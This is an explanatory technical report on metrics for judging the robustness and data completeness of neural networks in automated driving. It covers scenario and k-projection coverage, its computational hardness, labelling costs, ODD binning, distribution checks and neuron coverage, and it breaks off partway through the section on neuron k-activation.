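# Efficiently computable robustness and completeness metrics for neural networks in automated driving

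## What the metrics measure and where they come from

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable weights, which engineers set by training the network on examples rather than by writing rules. In automated vehicles, such networks find other road users in camera images, predict how they will move and, in some designs, steer. Robustness metrics measure how well a network's output stays acceptable when rain, noise, a half-hidden object or an attacker disturbs the input. Completeness metrics measure how fully the training or test data covers the conditions in which the vehicle will drive. People have to use such metrics to judge whether a network is safe enough, because they cannot tell by reading its weights.

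*nn-dependability-kit* (Cheng, Huang and Nührenberg, 2018) describes a typical chain of components for adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a safe distance behind the one in front. An object detector outputs a rectangle for each vehicle in the camera image, and a second module locates the edges of the car's own lane. Another neural network takes up to ten rectangles and the lane data, and outputs either the number of the vehicle to follow or "no target vehicle". If the image contains eight vehicles and the network outputs number nine, the cruise control has a target that does not exist. This can happen even when every processor works and no programmer has made a mistake, because the fault can lie entirely in the data and the training, for instance in how the network extrapolates between examples it classifies correctly.

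Other designs use neural networks more widely. *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles* (Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues, 2024) surveys systems that use several kinds of network, lately including large language models, to predict the paths of other road users. It also surveys end-to-end designs, in which learned components span the whole driving task. Developers often take a general-purpose network trained by someone else and train it further for their own task. This changes the weights, so earlier proofs and tests no longer apply, and an assessor has to measure the network that goes into the car.

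### Operating conditions, safety case and acceptance criterion

An automated vehicle has to drive safely only within its operational design domain (ODD), the set of conditions in which its maker designed the driving system to work. BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023), a glossary entry from the British standards body, includes restrictions on environment, geography, time of day and type of road among these conditions. The vocabulary entry *operational design domain* gives the example of a system built only for slow traffic on controlled-access freeways, in fair weather and with good lane markings. According to the University of York, a developer must demonstrate that the vehicle drives safely within the conditions, detects when they no longer hold, and then reaches a safe state or hands control back to a driver. A developer who cannot show that the vehicle is safe enough within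 the conditions may have to narrow them.

To measure completeness, engineers turn the ODD into a list of categories, each with a few values. Weather might be cloudy, rainy or sunny, and the road surface dry or wet. One value from each category makes a scenario class, such as a rainy night on a wet, straight road. The metric only counts listed conditions, so if the ODD includes snow but the weather category does not, a data set with no snowy images can still reach full coverage.

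A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated context. BSI's *PAS 1883*, a specification for describing ODDs, treats the ODD as an essential step in developing a safety case. On 24 June 2026, the United Nations forum for vehicle regulations adopted its first rules for fully driverless systems. The rules take a safety-case approach and set the safety of a competent human driver as the minimum, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), by the law firm Sidley, describes a draft from the same rule-making. It calls the safety case "the organizing mechanism" by which a manufacturer shows that it has identified hazards, reduced them and validated the system for its intended scope.

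Such an argument uses metrics in acceptance criteria, each of which sets a metric, a threshold and the measurement conditions in advance. As an invented example, the criterion for the claim "the network is robust" could be that the score for the correct answer falls by no more than 0.1 on average when fog and noise of stated strengths are added to the frozen test set. Setting the threshold beforehand matters because a team that has seen the result can choose a threshold that the network passes.

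### Why branch coverage does not carry over

Software engineers already use coverage metrics to judge whether they have tested a program enough. A program consists largely of decisions of the form "if this, do that", and these metrics record which branches the tests have reached. The strictest version in common use, modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), comes from avionics. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) explains that the tests must make each condition true at least once and false at least once, and show that it affects the decision independently of the others. The rule "brake if there is an obstacle and the car is moving" needs three tests, one with both conditions true and two with only one of them true. A rule with ten conditions joined by "and" needs eleven tests, so the testing effort grows roughly in proportion to the program's size.

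The nearest thing to a branch in a neural network is a neuron. Each neuron adds up its weighted inputs and passes the sum through an activation function. The common choice, ReLU, keeps a positive sum and replaces a negative one with zero, so the neuron is either on or off, much like an "if". But a network's behaviour depends on which neurons are on together. A layer of 256 neurons has 2^256 on-off combinations, or about 10^77. Each further neuron doubles that number, and practical networks may have millions. Some networks instead use a smooth activation function such as tanh, which contains no "if", so a single test executes every line of the code. *Quantitative Projection Coverage for Testing ML-enabled Autonomous Systems* (Cheng, Huang and Yasuoka, 2018) concludes that full structural coverage is trivial with smooth activation functions and intractable with ReLU.

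A simpler alternative is to require only that each neuron be on at least once, whatever its neighbours do. This takes little computation, but a single neuron usually has little influence on the final output. In *Testing Deep Neural Networks*, Sun, Huang and Kroening (2018) tried to keep more of the original idea with four criteria modelled on MC/DC, which track how changes in one layer cause changes in the next. Cheng and colleagues regard that work as complementary to their own, but they argue that a programmer writes a condition to tell one situation from another, whereas nobody assigns a meaning to an individual neuron, so covering its states is less likely to be informative about situations on the road. This is a reasonable objection, though it also applies to some of the metrics that the same group later proposed.

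### The eight metrics of 2018

Cheng, Nührenberg and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Dependability Metrics for Neural Networks*, set out to replace branch coverage with measures made for neural networks. The group worked at fortiss, the research institute of the state of Bavaria for software, and at the Japanese car-parts maker DENSO, and Cheng and colleagues presented the four-page paper at a conference on formal methods in Beijing that October. They organise the metrics around four attributes of a dependable network:

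- robustness against distortion and adversarial perturbation (small changes that an attacker chooses in order to cause an error);
- interpretability, meaning that engineers understand what the network has learned;
- completeness, meaning that the training data covers all important scenarios as far as possible;
- correctness, meaning that the network does its perception task without errors.

| Metric | What it measures | Attributes it serves |
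|---|---|---|
| Scenario coverage | Share of all pairs of operating conditions that occur in the data | Completeness, correctness |
| Neuron k-activation | Share of the on-off combinations of any k neurons in a layer that the data produces | Completeness, correctness |
| Neuron activation pattern | Share of inputs from one scenario class whose number of active neurons is far from the majority's | Robustness, completeness, interpretability |
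| Adversarial confidence loss (later "perturbation loss") | Average change in the correct answer's score under the worst of several perturbations | Robustness, correctness |
| Scenario-based performance degradation | Performance per scenario class, or performance discounted for missing classes | Completeness, correctness |
| Interpretation precision | Share of the sensitive image positions that lie on the object | Interpretability, correctness |
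| Occlusion sensitivity covering | Share of the object's positions where a small occlusion spoils the result | Robustness, interpretability |
| Weighted accuracy/confusion | Classification errors, weighted by danger | Correctness |

This report focuses on the metrics for robustness and completeness, so it describes weighted confusion and interpretation precision only briefly. Weighted confusion penalizes a network most heavily for mistaking a pedestrian for background, because that error can kill someone, and only lightly for the reverse mistake. Interpretation precision and occlusion sensitivity are calculated from the same test. An engineer moves a small patch across the image, runs the network at each position and records the probability of the correct class. Positions where the probability falls below a chosen threshold are "hot". In an example from Cheng and colleagues, an image of a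 pedestrian has nine hot positions, five of them on the body, and thirty positions cover the body in all. Interpretation precision is the share of hot positions that lie on the body, here 5/9, so almost half of what the network depends on is background. Occlusion sensitivity is the share of body positions that are hot, here 5/30. A low value is better because it means the network still detects the person when most parts of the body are covered one at a time.

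The links between metrics and attributes in the last column of the table rest on argument. Cheng and colleagues explain each link in a sentence or two, and some are loose. Scenario coverage, for example, depends only on the labels of the data, so two networks trained on the same images get the same value even if one of them misses every cyclist. It can help with correctness only indirectly, by showing which images the team still has to collect. The paper also sets no pass mark for any of the eight metrics, so an engineer who wants an acceptance criterion has to find the threshold elsewhere.

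### What "efficiently computable" means

The 2018 paper calls its metrics "efficiently computable" without defining the phrase, which can refer to any of three properties. A metric may have one of these properties and lack another.

One meaning concerns the amount of data. With 20 categories of three values each, there are 3^20 scenario classes, about 3.5 billion, which is too many to collect a test image for each. If the data only has to contain every pair of values from two different categories, there are 1,710 pairs to cover. The number of classes grows exponentially with the number of categories, while the number of pairs grows only with its square. Cheng and colleagues prove that a polynomial bound holds for pairs, triples or any other fixed group size. The guarantee weakens once experts add rules that exclude impossible combinations, such as sunshine at night. Determining which pairs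 remain possible then requires solving logical satisfiability problems, for which no polynomial-time method is known, though solvers often work well in practice. The bound also doesn't include the work of labelling every image by hand.

For metrics that run the network, the natural unit of computation is the forward pass, which is one evaluation of the network on one input. Here, a metric is efficient if the engineer can state the number of passes in advance. Recording which neurons are on takes one pass per image. Perturbation loss takes one pass for the original image and one for each altered copy, so testing seven simple perturbations of 10,000 images takes 80,000 passes. Attacks that use the network's gradients take more. The occlusion metrics require a pass for every position of the patch, which may mean hundreds per image. Scenario coverage requires no passes.

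Engineers will care most about whether the calculation finishes on the network they intend to ship. A metric that needs a fixed number of forward passes scales well, because a network fast enough to run in a moving car is also fast enough to test. Formal verification, which tries to prove a property for every input in a set, scales far worse. In *Neural Networks for Safety-Critical Applications*, Cheng, Diehl and colleagues (2017) found that exact verification could time out on a highway motion predictor with only four layers of 60 neurons. Verifiers have improved since, but networks have also grown. Ullrich and colleagues wrote in 2024 that formal proofs of safety "cannot be expected at this stage" for the complex architectures now in use.

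The verification literature also uses the word "complete", in a sense unrelated to data. A verifier is sound if its proofs are correct, and complete if, given enough time, it settles every question with a proof or a counterexample. Reluplex and Planet, both from 2017, are complete. A faster tool may be sound but incomplete, meaning that it sometimes returns "unknown" for a property that holds. Neither kind of tool shows whether the training data included conditions such as rain. Here, "completeness" always refers to data, and a verifier that settles every question is called exact.

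### The toolbox and the missing test

Cheng and colleagues define their metrics and illustrate them on a few images. They do not test whether networks with better values make fewer dangerous errors on the road. In their closing remarks, they name a "complete and validated set" of metrics as the ultimate goal and mention a software tool with which they meant to evaluate the metrics' usefulness in industrial projects.

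The open-source toolbox nn-dependability-kit followed within months. It includes several of the 2018 metrics and adds a generator that proposes the next scenario to collect, a formal verifier, and a monitor that warns during driving when the on-off pattern of the neurons is unlike any in the training data. Cheng and colleagues place these features in a safety-case diagram. Its top goal is that the network functions correctly, and its branches follow the product's life from data collection to operation. The project's repository contains worked examples on public sets of traffic signs and road scenes. According to its documentation, the verifier may not handle very deep networks, and users should analyse only the layers near the output.

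The best-known claim for the toolbox comes from Cheng and colleagues, who write that a proprietary version served "to improve the quality" of a level 3 highway driving component developed by Audi. At level 3, the car drives itself under limited conditions and a human takes over on request. Cheng and colleagues later say, more cautiously, that the toolbox helped to "understand" the component's quality. They give no figures, so a reader cannot tell which metric revealed what, or whether the component became safer. Audi and DENSO both funded the research. The statement is fair evidence that an industrial team found the tools usable, but it gives little support for any broader conclusion.

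Later uses have not filled the gap. *Application of the Neural Network Dependability Kit in Real-World Environments* (Sahu, Vállez and colleagues, 2020) applies the toolbox to retina images and tunnel cameras, and reports what the developers learned about their own networks. A real test would compute each metric for many networks and compare the values with an independent count of failures in driving or in realistic simulation.

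## Measuring which operating conditions the data covers

Scenario coverage is the only one of the eight metrics that engineers can compute before they have a network. In their paper on the theory, Cheng and colleagues extend it from pairs of categories to groups of any size k. The resulting metric, k-projection coverage, is the share of all feasible combinations of values from any k categories that occur in the data. The idea comes from combinatorial testing, where engineers look for a small set of tests that covers every combination of two or three settings at least once. It also fits car industry practice. ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, highly recommends that developers analyse equivalence classes when they derive test cases. These are groups of inputs that developers expect the system to treat alike, and scenario classes are one example.

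### From a list of categories to a ratio

People who know the ODD first choose the categories and list the values of each. Every image must get exactly one value per category, so the values may not overlap or leave gaps. If the weather category offers only cloudy, rainy and sunny, an image taken in sleet fits none of them. Annotators then label the data, and experts list which combinations of values cannot occur. A program sets up a table with one cell for each feasible combination of k values and marks every cell for which it finds an image. Coverage is the fraction of cells that are marked.

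The motorway example that Cheng and colleagues supply with nn-dependability-kit has five categories:

| Category | Values |
|---|---|
| Weather | cloudy, rainy, sunny |
| Time | day, night |
| Lane | inner, outer |
| Curvature | straight, left bend, right bend |
| Surface | dry, wet |

These values form 3 × 2 × 2 × 3 × 2 = 72 scenario classes. To count the possible pairs of values, the program multiplies the sizes of every two categories and adds the ten products, which gives 57. The example data consists of six photographs of the A9 motorway near Munich, each from a different class, so they cover 6/72, or 8.3%, of the classes. Each photograph contains ten pairs, but many repeat. The six together contain 32 different pairs, so the pair coverage is 32/57, or 56%. The toolbox then computes which scenario class would add the most new pairs. In this case it is a cloudy night on the inner lane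 of a dry right-hand bend, which would add seven and raise the pair coverage to 39/57, or 68%.

Experts can exclude a sunny night with the constraint 0 ≤ sunny + night ≤ 1, where each term is 1 if the image has that value and 0 otherwise. This removes one of the 57 pairs and 12 of the 72 scenario classes. The six photographs now cover 32/56 of the pairs, so coverage rises slightly even though no images were added. Because every exclusion shrinks the denominator, a reviewer should check the list of constraints as carefully as the data.

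Full pair coverage needs at least nine images in this example, because weather and curvature alone form nine pairs and an image can show only one of them. Nine are also enough. This set contains all 56 feasible pairs:

| Image | Weather | Time | Lane | Curvature | Surface |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | sunny | day | inner | straight | dry |
| 2 | sunny | day | outer | left bend | dry |
| 3 | sunny | day | inner | right bend | wet |
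| 4 | cloudy | day | outer | straight | wet |
| 5 | cloudy | night | inner | left bend | dry |
| 6 | cloudy | night | outer | right bend | wet |
| 7 | rainy | night | inner | straight | dry |
| 8 | rainy | day | outer | left bend | wet |
| 9 | rainy | day | outer | right bend | dry |

A stricter expert might also rule out the combination of rain and a dry road, which images 7 and 9 show. The nine photographs score 100% for coverage, even though they are too few to serve as a test set for a perception network.

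Adding categories helps less than one might expect. Cheng and colleagues remark that a realistic ODD can easily have 40 categories, which means at least 2^40 scenario classes, or about a trillion. If each category is a yes-or-no question, there are 3,120 pairs of answers, and nine images can cover them all. In the first image, every answer is "no". Each category's answer is "yes" in five of the other eight images, and no two categories have the same five. There are 56 ways to choose five images from eight, which is enough for 40 categories. Any two sets of five share at least two images, and each includes an image that the other lacks. Together with the first image, this gives every two categories all four combinations of yes and no.

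Covering larger groups of conditions is a stricter requirement. The motorway example has 127 feasible triples, and each image contains ten, so the nine images above cover at most 90. Full triple coverage takes at least 18 images. Since 18 images is still a small data set, this suggests that a team should treat full pair coverage as a minimum, not as evidence that it has enough data.

Figures from these papers are worth recomputing. The projection-coverage paper by Cheng and colleagues gives 10,260 as the number of triples for 20 categories of three values each, but the correct number is 30,780. There are 1,140 ways to choose three categories from 20, and each choice has 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 combinations. Multiplying by 9 instead of 27 gives the printed figure. The first example in the metrics paper by Cheng and colleagues has three kinds of weather, three road surfaces and two road shapes, which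 makes 9 + 6 + 6 = 21 pairs. Two images that differ in every category cover 6/21 of the pairs, and a well-chosen third raises this to 9/21.

### Asking for more data where it matters

One image per cell is a low bar, and some conditions deserve more data than others. Cheng and colleagues therefore let experts attach weights to the values. The full formula is:

coverage = Σ min(N(c), W(c)) / Σ W(c)

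Both sums run over every feasible combination c of values from k different categories. N(c) is the number of data points that show the combination, and W(c) is the number required, which is the product of the weights that the experts give to the individual values. If rain and night each have weight 3 and all other values have weight 1, full pair coverage requires nine images of rainy nights, three of rainy days and one of a cloudy day. Because of the minimum in the numerator, images beyond the required number don't raise the score, so extra images of cloudy days cannot make up for a missing image of a rainy night. If all weights are 1, the formula reduces to the share of marked cells.

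The definition also allows adding the weights, which would require six images of a rainy night, or taking the largest weight, which would require three. This choice can change the result as much as the weights themselves, so an acceptance criterion has to include it.

Cheng and colleagues illustrate the formula with six data points in three categories of three values, where every value has weight 2. Three of the points belong to one scenario class, two to another and one to a third, and these classes have no values in common. For single values (k = 1), each category requires 2 + 2 + 2 points, of which the data provides 2 + 2 + 1, so coverage is 15/18, or 83%. For pairs (k = 2), each of the 27 cells requires 2 × 2 = 4 points, or 108 in total. The data provides 3 + 2 + 1 for each pair of categories, or 18 in total, so coverage falls to 18/108, or 17%. If every weight were 1, pair coverage would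 be 9/27, or 33%. Readers therefore need to know k and the weights to interpret a coverage figure.

### How hard the computation is

Covering every scenario class would take exponentially many images, and even measuring that coverage is hard. The denominator is the number of classes that satisfy all the experts' constraints, and Cheng and colleagues show that computing the exact coverage is #P-hard. This means it is at least as hard as counting the solutions to a set of logical conditions, which is in turn at least as hard as finding out whether any solution exists.

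Limiting the metric to groups of k categories eases both difficulties. With n categories of v values each and a largest weight of β, the polynomial bound on the data is C(n,k) × v^k × β^k points, where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k categories. Without constraints, a program can also compute the coverage in polynomial time by filling in a table. With constraints, it fixes the k values of each cell and uses a satisfiability solver to look for values of the other categories that break no rule. This problem is in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check but may be hard to find. For pairs drawn from 20 three-valued categories, the program needs at most 1,710 solver queries, each small if the experts have written a few dozen simple rules.

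Finding the best data to collect next is harder. Cheng and colleagues give a fast method that is guaranteed to produce the smallest possible set, but only for single values. The method picks a value that still lacks data from each category, combines these values into one scenario class, and repeats until no value lacks data. This works because the categories do not affect one another when there are no constraints. The method never needs more than v × β new classes.

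For triples, even choosing a single best image is NP-hard. Cheng and colleagues prove this using 3-SAT, a standard hard problem in which each clause forbids one combination of true and false for three variables. They turn the variables into categories and mark the forbidden combinations as already covered. A new scenario class then fills an empty cell in every group of three categories exactly when it avoids all the forbidden combinations, and so solves the 3-SAT problem. A fast method for choosing the best image would therefore solve 3-SAT quickly. For pairs, the paper cites a 2011 survey that left open whether finding the smallest test set is NP-complete.

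The tool therefore passes the choice to a solver for 0-1 integer programming, which sets variables to 0 or 1 to maximise a sum under linear constraints. Each value of each category has a variable, and exactly one per category must be 1. Each cell that still lacks data also has a variable. For the pair "night, wet", the constraint 0 ≤ night + wet − 2 × cell ≤ 1 forces the cell's variable to be 1 when both values are 1, and 0 otherwise. The solver maximises the number of newly filled cells and finds one scenario class per run. Rules such as the ban on sunny nights are added as further constraints. Choosing the best class in each run does not guarantee the smallest set overall, but this hardly matters for a team that collects images over months.

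Cheng and colleagues applied this metric to a detector for cars ahead, using CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. They chose six categories: weather, straight or curved road, one or two lanes, the lane the car is in, whether there is a vehicle ahead, and whether there is an oncoming vehicle. Values from different categories form 70 pairs, one of which is impossible because a car cannot be in the second lane of a one-lane road. They started with five randomly captured images. The solver then proposed six more scenario classes one at a time, and a plug-in set up each scene in the simulator and captured an image. The eleven images together covered all 69 feasible pairs. The published coverage tables list a generated image in every cell for sunny or cloudy weather, which suggests that the five starting images all showed rain, the kind of gap this metric is good at exposing.

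Generated images are practical because their labels are known in advance. The prototype can also pass the simulator's output through an image-generating network to make it look more like a photograph. The experiment shows that the tool chain works, but Cheng and colleagues do not report whether the detector improved or whether it behaves the same way on simulated rain as on real rain. An assessor should therefore ask for separate coverage figures for real and synthetic data, as well as for training and test data.

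### Conditions missing from the list

Since the ratio cannot reveal a condition that is missing from the list, the team has to check the list by other means. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025) reviews methods that fit ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for the safety of AI in road vehicles. One is the hazard and operability study (HAZOP), from conventional safety engineering. Experts apply guide words such as "no", "less" and "wrong" to the data requirements and ask what each would mean. Applying "no" to pedestrians at night, for instance, may expose a gap in the data. The method is systematic, but it takes a lot of work and depends on the experts' judgement. The paper also recommends error guessing, in which engineers use their experience of similar systems to name likely failures, such as a camera system mistaking a shadow for an obstacle, each of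 which may suggest a new category.

Checks based on recorded driving rely less on imagination. *What Did I Learn?* (Braat, Buermann and colleagues, 2025) describes two such measures by De Gelder and colleagues. Much like k-projection coverage, Type I coverage measures how much of the ODD the recordings cover. Type II coverage measures how much of the recorded driving fits the list of scenario categories. A low Type II value means that the vehicles often meet situations that fit none of the listed categories.

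Braat and colleagues apply the first of these to nuPlan, a public set of driving data. They turn each recorded moment into a graph of lanes, crossings and road users, and search it for nine patterns, such as entering a roundabout or following another vehicle. They label a moment "unknown" if it matches none of the nine, and these moments are a natural place to look for missing categories. A team that works with ordinary labels can get a similar effect by adding the value "other" to every category and tracking how often annotators choose it. Neither approach finds conditions that the recording vehicles never met, such as snow if the fleet never drove in it.

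### Wrong labels and the cost of labelling

Missing labels make the coverage ratio too low, which errs on the safe side, because an image without a label fills no cell. A wrong label can make the ratio too high by filling a cell that is really empty. In the motorway example, labelling one image of a dry road as wet can add as many as four false pairs. If one image is enough to fill a cell, one wrong label can hide a gap. Rare conditions are most vulnerable to this error because they have few correctly labelled images.

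Abbaspour and colleagues treat labels as something to test. One of their example requirements is a data set of at least 10,000 images, all fully annotated. A set of 11,000 images with only 9,500 annotated fails, although it is large enough. Another requirement limits the occlusion of pedestrians to 70%. An image labelled as 70% fails if the annotator measured the occlusion wrongly, even though 70% is within the limit. Such checks catch procedural faults, but someone still has to recheck a sample of the images to find out how many weather labels are wrong, ideally those that are the only image in their cell.

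Labelling is also the main cost of the metric. *SCOUT* (Yildiz, Thornton and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Stanford University and the self-driving company Nuro, describes an attempt to reduce it. The team used 90,000 scenes of 5 to 15 seconds from Nuro's vehicles. The labels state which of 68 types of traffic conflict occur in a scene, such as a car turning across another's path. The team fine-tuned a vision-language model with 12 billion parameters on a small labelled part of the data and used it to label the other 80,000 scenes. They then trained a much smaller network, SCOUT, to reproduce those labels. Its input is the internal features that the vehicle's perception system has already computed, so it does not need to process the video.

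| Labeller | Time per scene | Graphics memory | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotator | 10–15 min | none | reference |
| Fine-tuned vision-language model | 69.4 s | 42.7 GB | 0.84 |
| SCOUT | 7.3 s | 1.6 GB | 0.80 |
| Logistic regression on the same features | 2.4 s | 0.4 GB | 0.58 |

The F1 score combines precision, the share of a labeller's positive labels that are correct, with recall, the share of true cases that the labeller finds. A perfect score is 1. People would need 15,000 to 22,500 hours to label all 90,000 scenes, while SCOUT would need about 180. That saving could determine whether a team measures coverage on all its fleet data or only on a sample.

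The accuracy figures need more caution. Yildiz and colleagues call their reference labels human, but they came from a mostly automated annotation program designed by experts, so the scores partly measure how closely one program's output matches another's. Two results for the vision-language model are also hard to reconcile. It gets every label right in 76.2% of scenes, yet only 84.5% of individual labels agree with the reference. Both can be true only if about two thirds of the labels in the remaining scenes are wrong, which would be an unusual pattern of errors.

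SCOUT's average precision is 0.82, so nearly one in five of its positive labels is wrong. A cell that contains only one image with such a label therefore has a similar chance of being empty. Requiring several images per cell helps, but less than multiplying the error rates would suggest, because a labeller tends to repeat the same mistake on similar scenes. SCOUT also reads the features of the perception system under assessment. If that system cannot tell a motorcycle from a bicycle, SCOUT may be unable to as well, and the coverage report would then miss a weakness it should reveal. A sensible approach is to have such a tool propose labels and people check the cells with few images.

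### Cutting continuous parameters into bins

Rain intensity, distance, speed and the height of the sun are continuous, so engineers have to divide their ranges into bins. The coverage ratio depends on where they place the boundaries and how narrow they make the bins. If the bins are wide, a few images fill them all and dangerous conditions may go untested, but narrowing them eventually creates too many combinations to cover.

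The most detailed recent treatment comes from aviation, where the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has made coverage an explicit objective. In its concept paper for machine learning, EASA expects the test data to cover the whole ODD with the necessary completeness and representativeness, but it sets no metric or threshold. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems* (Stefani, Christensen et al., 2026), from the German Aerospace Center, proposes a procedure to fill this gap. Engineers first merge related parameters, such as the type and intensity of precipitation. They then study which parameters depend on each other, exclude combinations that are impossible or harmless, and divide the rest into bins, with finer bins where small changes affect safety more. Finally, they list the combinations that contain no data and generate scenarios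 for them.

The team tried this on a neural network that advises pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes close. Five parameters, divided into 100, 32, 32, 60 and 9 bins, form 55,296,000 combinations. The team reduced this to 192,000 by assuming that the other aircraft flies level and by ignoring the previous advice. It then used two rules to exclude more combinations. The first rule excludes vertical gaps that are too large for a conflict, which is a gap under 100 feet. The aircraft's altitudes can approach by at most 3,200 feet per minute, so if the aircraft will be closest in t seconds, a conflict is possible only if the present gap is smaller than 100 feet plus what they can close in that time. The second rule excludes aircraft that are moving apart vertically. This left 76,416 combinations, 60% fewer. The 1.97 million rows of existing simulation data covered only 2,001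 of them, or 2.6%.

Stefani and colleagues state that their reduction preserves every combination that matters for safety. This is convincing for the altitude rule, which follows from physics. The second rule holds only while both aircraft keep their vertical speeds, and the network's own advice can change them. By far the largest cut, from 55 million to 192,000, comes from the decision to leave out aircraft that climb or descend, which narrows the ODD under test. An assessor should check whether each reduction follows from physics or from a choice of scope.

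For road vehicles, the same steps would apply to parameters such as a pedestrian's distance and speed. The team's standard is stricter than pair coverage because it requires data in every combination of bins. In the aircraft example, the three remaining parameters form 192,000 combinations before the two rules are applied, but only 11,120 pairs. Stefani and colleagues point out that a scenario in a bin shows only that the test exercised that region, not that the network behaved correctly there. Their coverage also applies only to the inputs. Two inputs far apart in the table may produce almost the same activations in the network, which is one reason to measure the coverage of neuron activations too.

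### Thin cells and wrong proportions

Under the unweighted metric, a cell with one image counts as much as a cell with ten thousand. Braat and colleagues correct for this by choosing a desired number n of examples for each kind of scene and defining its coverage as min(n, c)/n, where c is the number of such examples in the training data. With n = 100, a kind of scene with 20 examples has a coverage of 0.2. This is the weighted formula of Cheng and colleagues applied to one cell at a time. It gives a separate result for each kind of scene, so an almost empty cell is visible even when the average is high.

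Braat and colleagues then multiply the coverage by one minus a complexity score, because they assume that a network needs more examples to learn a busy intersection than an empty road. They report that the product, which they call competence, correlates with how well a trained path planner performs on the same data. Few other results link a coverage figure to a network's performance, though a correlation within one data set is weak evidence about dangerous errors on the road. The team took a snapshot every half second, so a car that waits 20 seconds at a crossing adds 40 nearly identical examples to the counts. Counting separate encounters instead of frames would make c more accurate.

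Data can be complete without being representative, which means following the distribution of conditions that the ODD prescribes. *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) shows this with data from the same kind of aircraft simulation. Values for the difference in altitude occupied about 90% of the bins, but most of the values lay within 500 feet of zero, whereas the target distribution extended over 2,800 feet on either side.

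The team measures such a mismatch with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, Σ P(x) × log(P(x)/Q(x)), where P(x) is the target share of data in bin x and Q(x) is the actual share in the data set. The divergence is zero when the two distributions match. The team proposes calling values below 0.05 excellent and values of 0.5 or more a failure, and presents these limits as engineering guidance, not regulation. The altitude data scored 1.04, which is a failure by these limits.

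The team also tried the chi-squared test, which EASA's draft means of compliance mentions for this purpose. The test rejected even the parameter that matched its target almost perfectly, because with so many rows even tiny deviations are statistically significant. The team instead computes Cramér's V, defined as √(χ²/n), where χ² is the test statistic and n the number of data points. The published values of V appear to be about ten times too small. For the well-matched parameter, V = 0.0013 with at most 1.97 million rows would mean a χ² of about 3, far too small for the test to reject with 100 bins. The paper also mentions dividing by the degrees of freedom, which may explain the discrepancy, since 100 bins give 99 degrees of freedom and √99 is about ten. With the printed formula, the altitude data would score about 1.7 instead of 0.17 and would fail, in agreement with the other measure,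 instead of rating "good". Anyone who uses these thresholds should compute V from the printed formula.

Stefani and colleagues check representativeness before completeness. They argue that correcting the distribution requires adding data, which changes the mix of combinations and invalidates any earlier completeness check. But adding data can never empty a cell in the table of combinations, which weakens this argument. A more serious problem is that filling the table can distort the distribution. A team that collects rainy nights to fill its table ends up with a larger share of them than occurs on the road, so its average error rate no longer describes normal driving. It is better to keep two test sets, one sampled in realistic proportions to estimate how often the network fails, and one built to fill the table.

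The target distribution may be wrong. For the aircraft data, the team assumed a broad normal distribution but acknowledges that real encounters cluster near small altitude differences, so the assumption explains part of the failure. They prefer to base the distribution on measured data from operation, then reference simulations, then physical reasoning, and they use expert opinion only if nothing else is available. They also fix the number of bins in advance and forbid changing it to make the data pass. On completeness, they report that EASA's draft includes an objective for covering the ODD parameters in pairs, which is close to what Cheng and colleagues proposed for cars in 2018.

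### Performance by scenario class

In their metrics paper, Cheng and colleagues suggest two ways to combine coverage with the network's performance, under the name scenario-based performance degradation. Engineers can report performance separately for each scenario. Or they can take one overall figure, such as accuracy or the mean time between failures, and discount it for missing scenarios, using scenario coverage as the discount factor. The paper describes the idea in only a few lines and gives no formula or example.

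If the discount is a plain multiplication, a network with 95% accuracy on the six motorway photographs would score 0.95 × 32/57 = 0.53. Adding the one image that the solver proposed would raise the score to 0.65, and a few more well-chosen images would bring it close to 0.95, without any change to the network. The product is not a probability, and high accuracy in common conditions can offset missing data in dangerous ones. On a project dashboard, it may be a useful reminder that the headline accuracy covers only part of the ODD, but it is a poor basis for an acceptance criterion.

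Reporting performance class by class is more useful, because it shows where the network is weak. With 72 classes or more, many will contain only a few images, so engineers will usually have to report by single values and pairs of values instead, for example the accuracy on all images taken at night in the rain. Each figure needs the number of images beside it, because a perfect score on a few images is weak evidence. A network that errs on one image in ten still gets ten out of ten right about a third of the time.

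## Measuring coverage inside the network

Scenario coverage depends on people to choose the categories and assign the labels. Cheng and colleagues propose also measuring coverage on the network's activation patterns, which show which neurons are on and which are off for each image. They rely on the observation that neurons near the output respond to high-level features, which in a traffic scene might be a wheel or a pair of legs. If "on" means that the network has detected a feature, each on-off combination describes a situation as the network represents it. These combinations need no labels, so they could in principle reveal gaps that the experts' list misses.

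However, the group's own objection to structural coverage, that nobody assigns a meaning to a neuron, applies here too. Unlike a lack of rainy-night images, the fact that neurons 17 and 203 are never on together doesn't help a team decide what to film next.

### Neuron coverage and neuron k-activation

Pei, Cao and colleagues introduced the simplest of these metrics in *DeepXplore* (2017), a system for testing neural networks. Neuron coverage is the share of neurons whose output exceeds a threshold for at least one test input:

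neuron coverage = neurons above the threshold for at least one input / all neurons

Neuron coverage counts a neuron as covered if it exceeds the threshold for at least one input, but the formula in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020) requires it to do so for all inputs. This is presumably a slip, since coverage would then fall as tests are added.

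Neuron coverage depends heavily on the threshold. In *Is Neuron Coverage Needed to Make Person Detection More Robust?*, Pavlitskaya, Yıkmış and Zöllner (2022) measured one detector on one set of test images and found coverage of 65% at a threshold of 0.25, 56% at 0.5 and 2.6% at 0.75.

Pei and colleagues argue that neuron coverage is a much better measure of test thoroughness than code coverage. On three networks that read handwritten digits, the 10,000 images of the standard MNIST test set reached a neuron coverage of only 57.7%, 76.4% and 83.6%. A test set can therefore still improve its neuron coverage when its code coverage is almost complete, but this does not show that the remaining neurons contain undetected faults.

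Neuron k-activation, the version by Cheng and colleagues, applies the idea of k-projection coverage to the neurons of one layer. Each neuron is a category with two values, on and off. For a layer of c neurons, the formula is:

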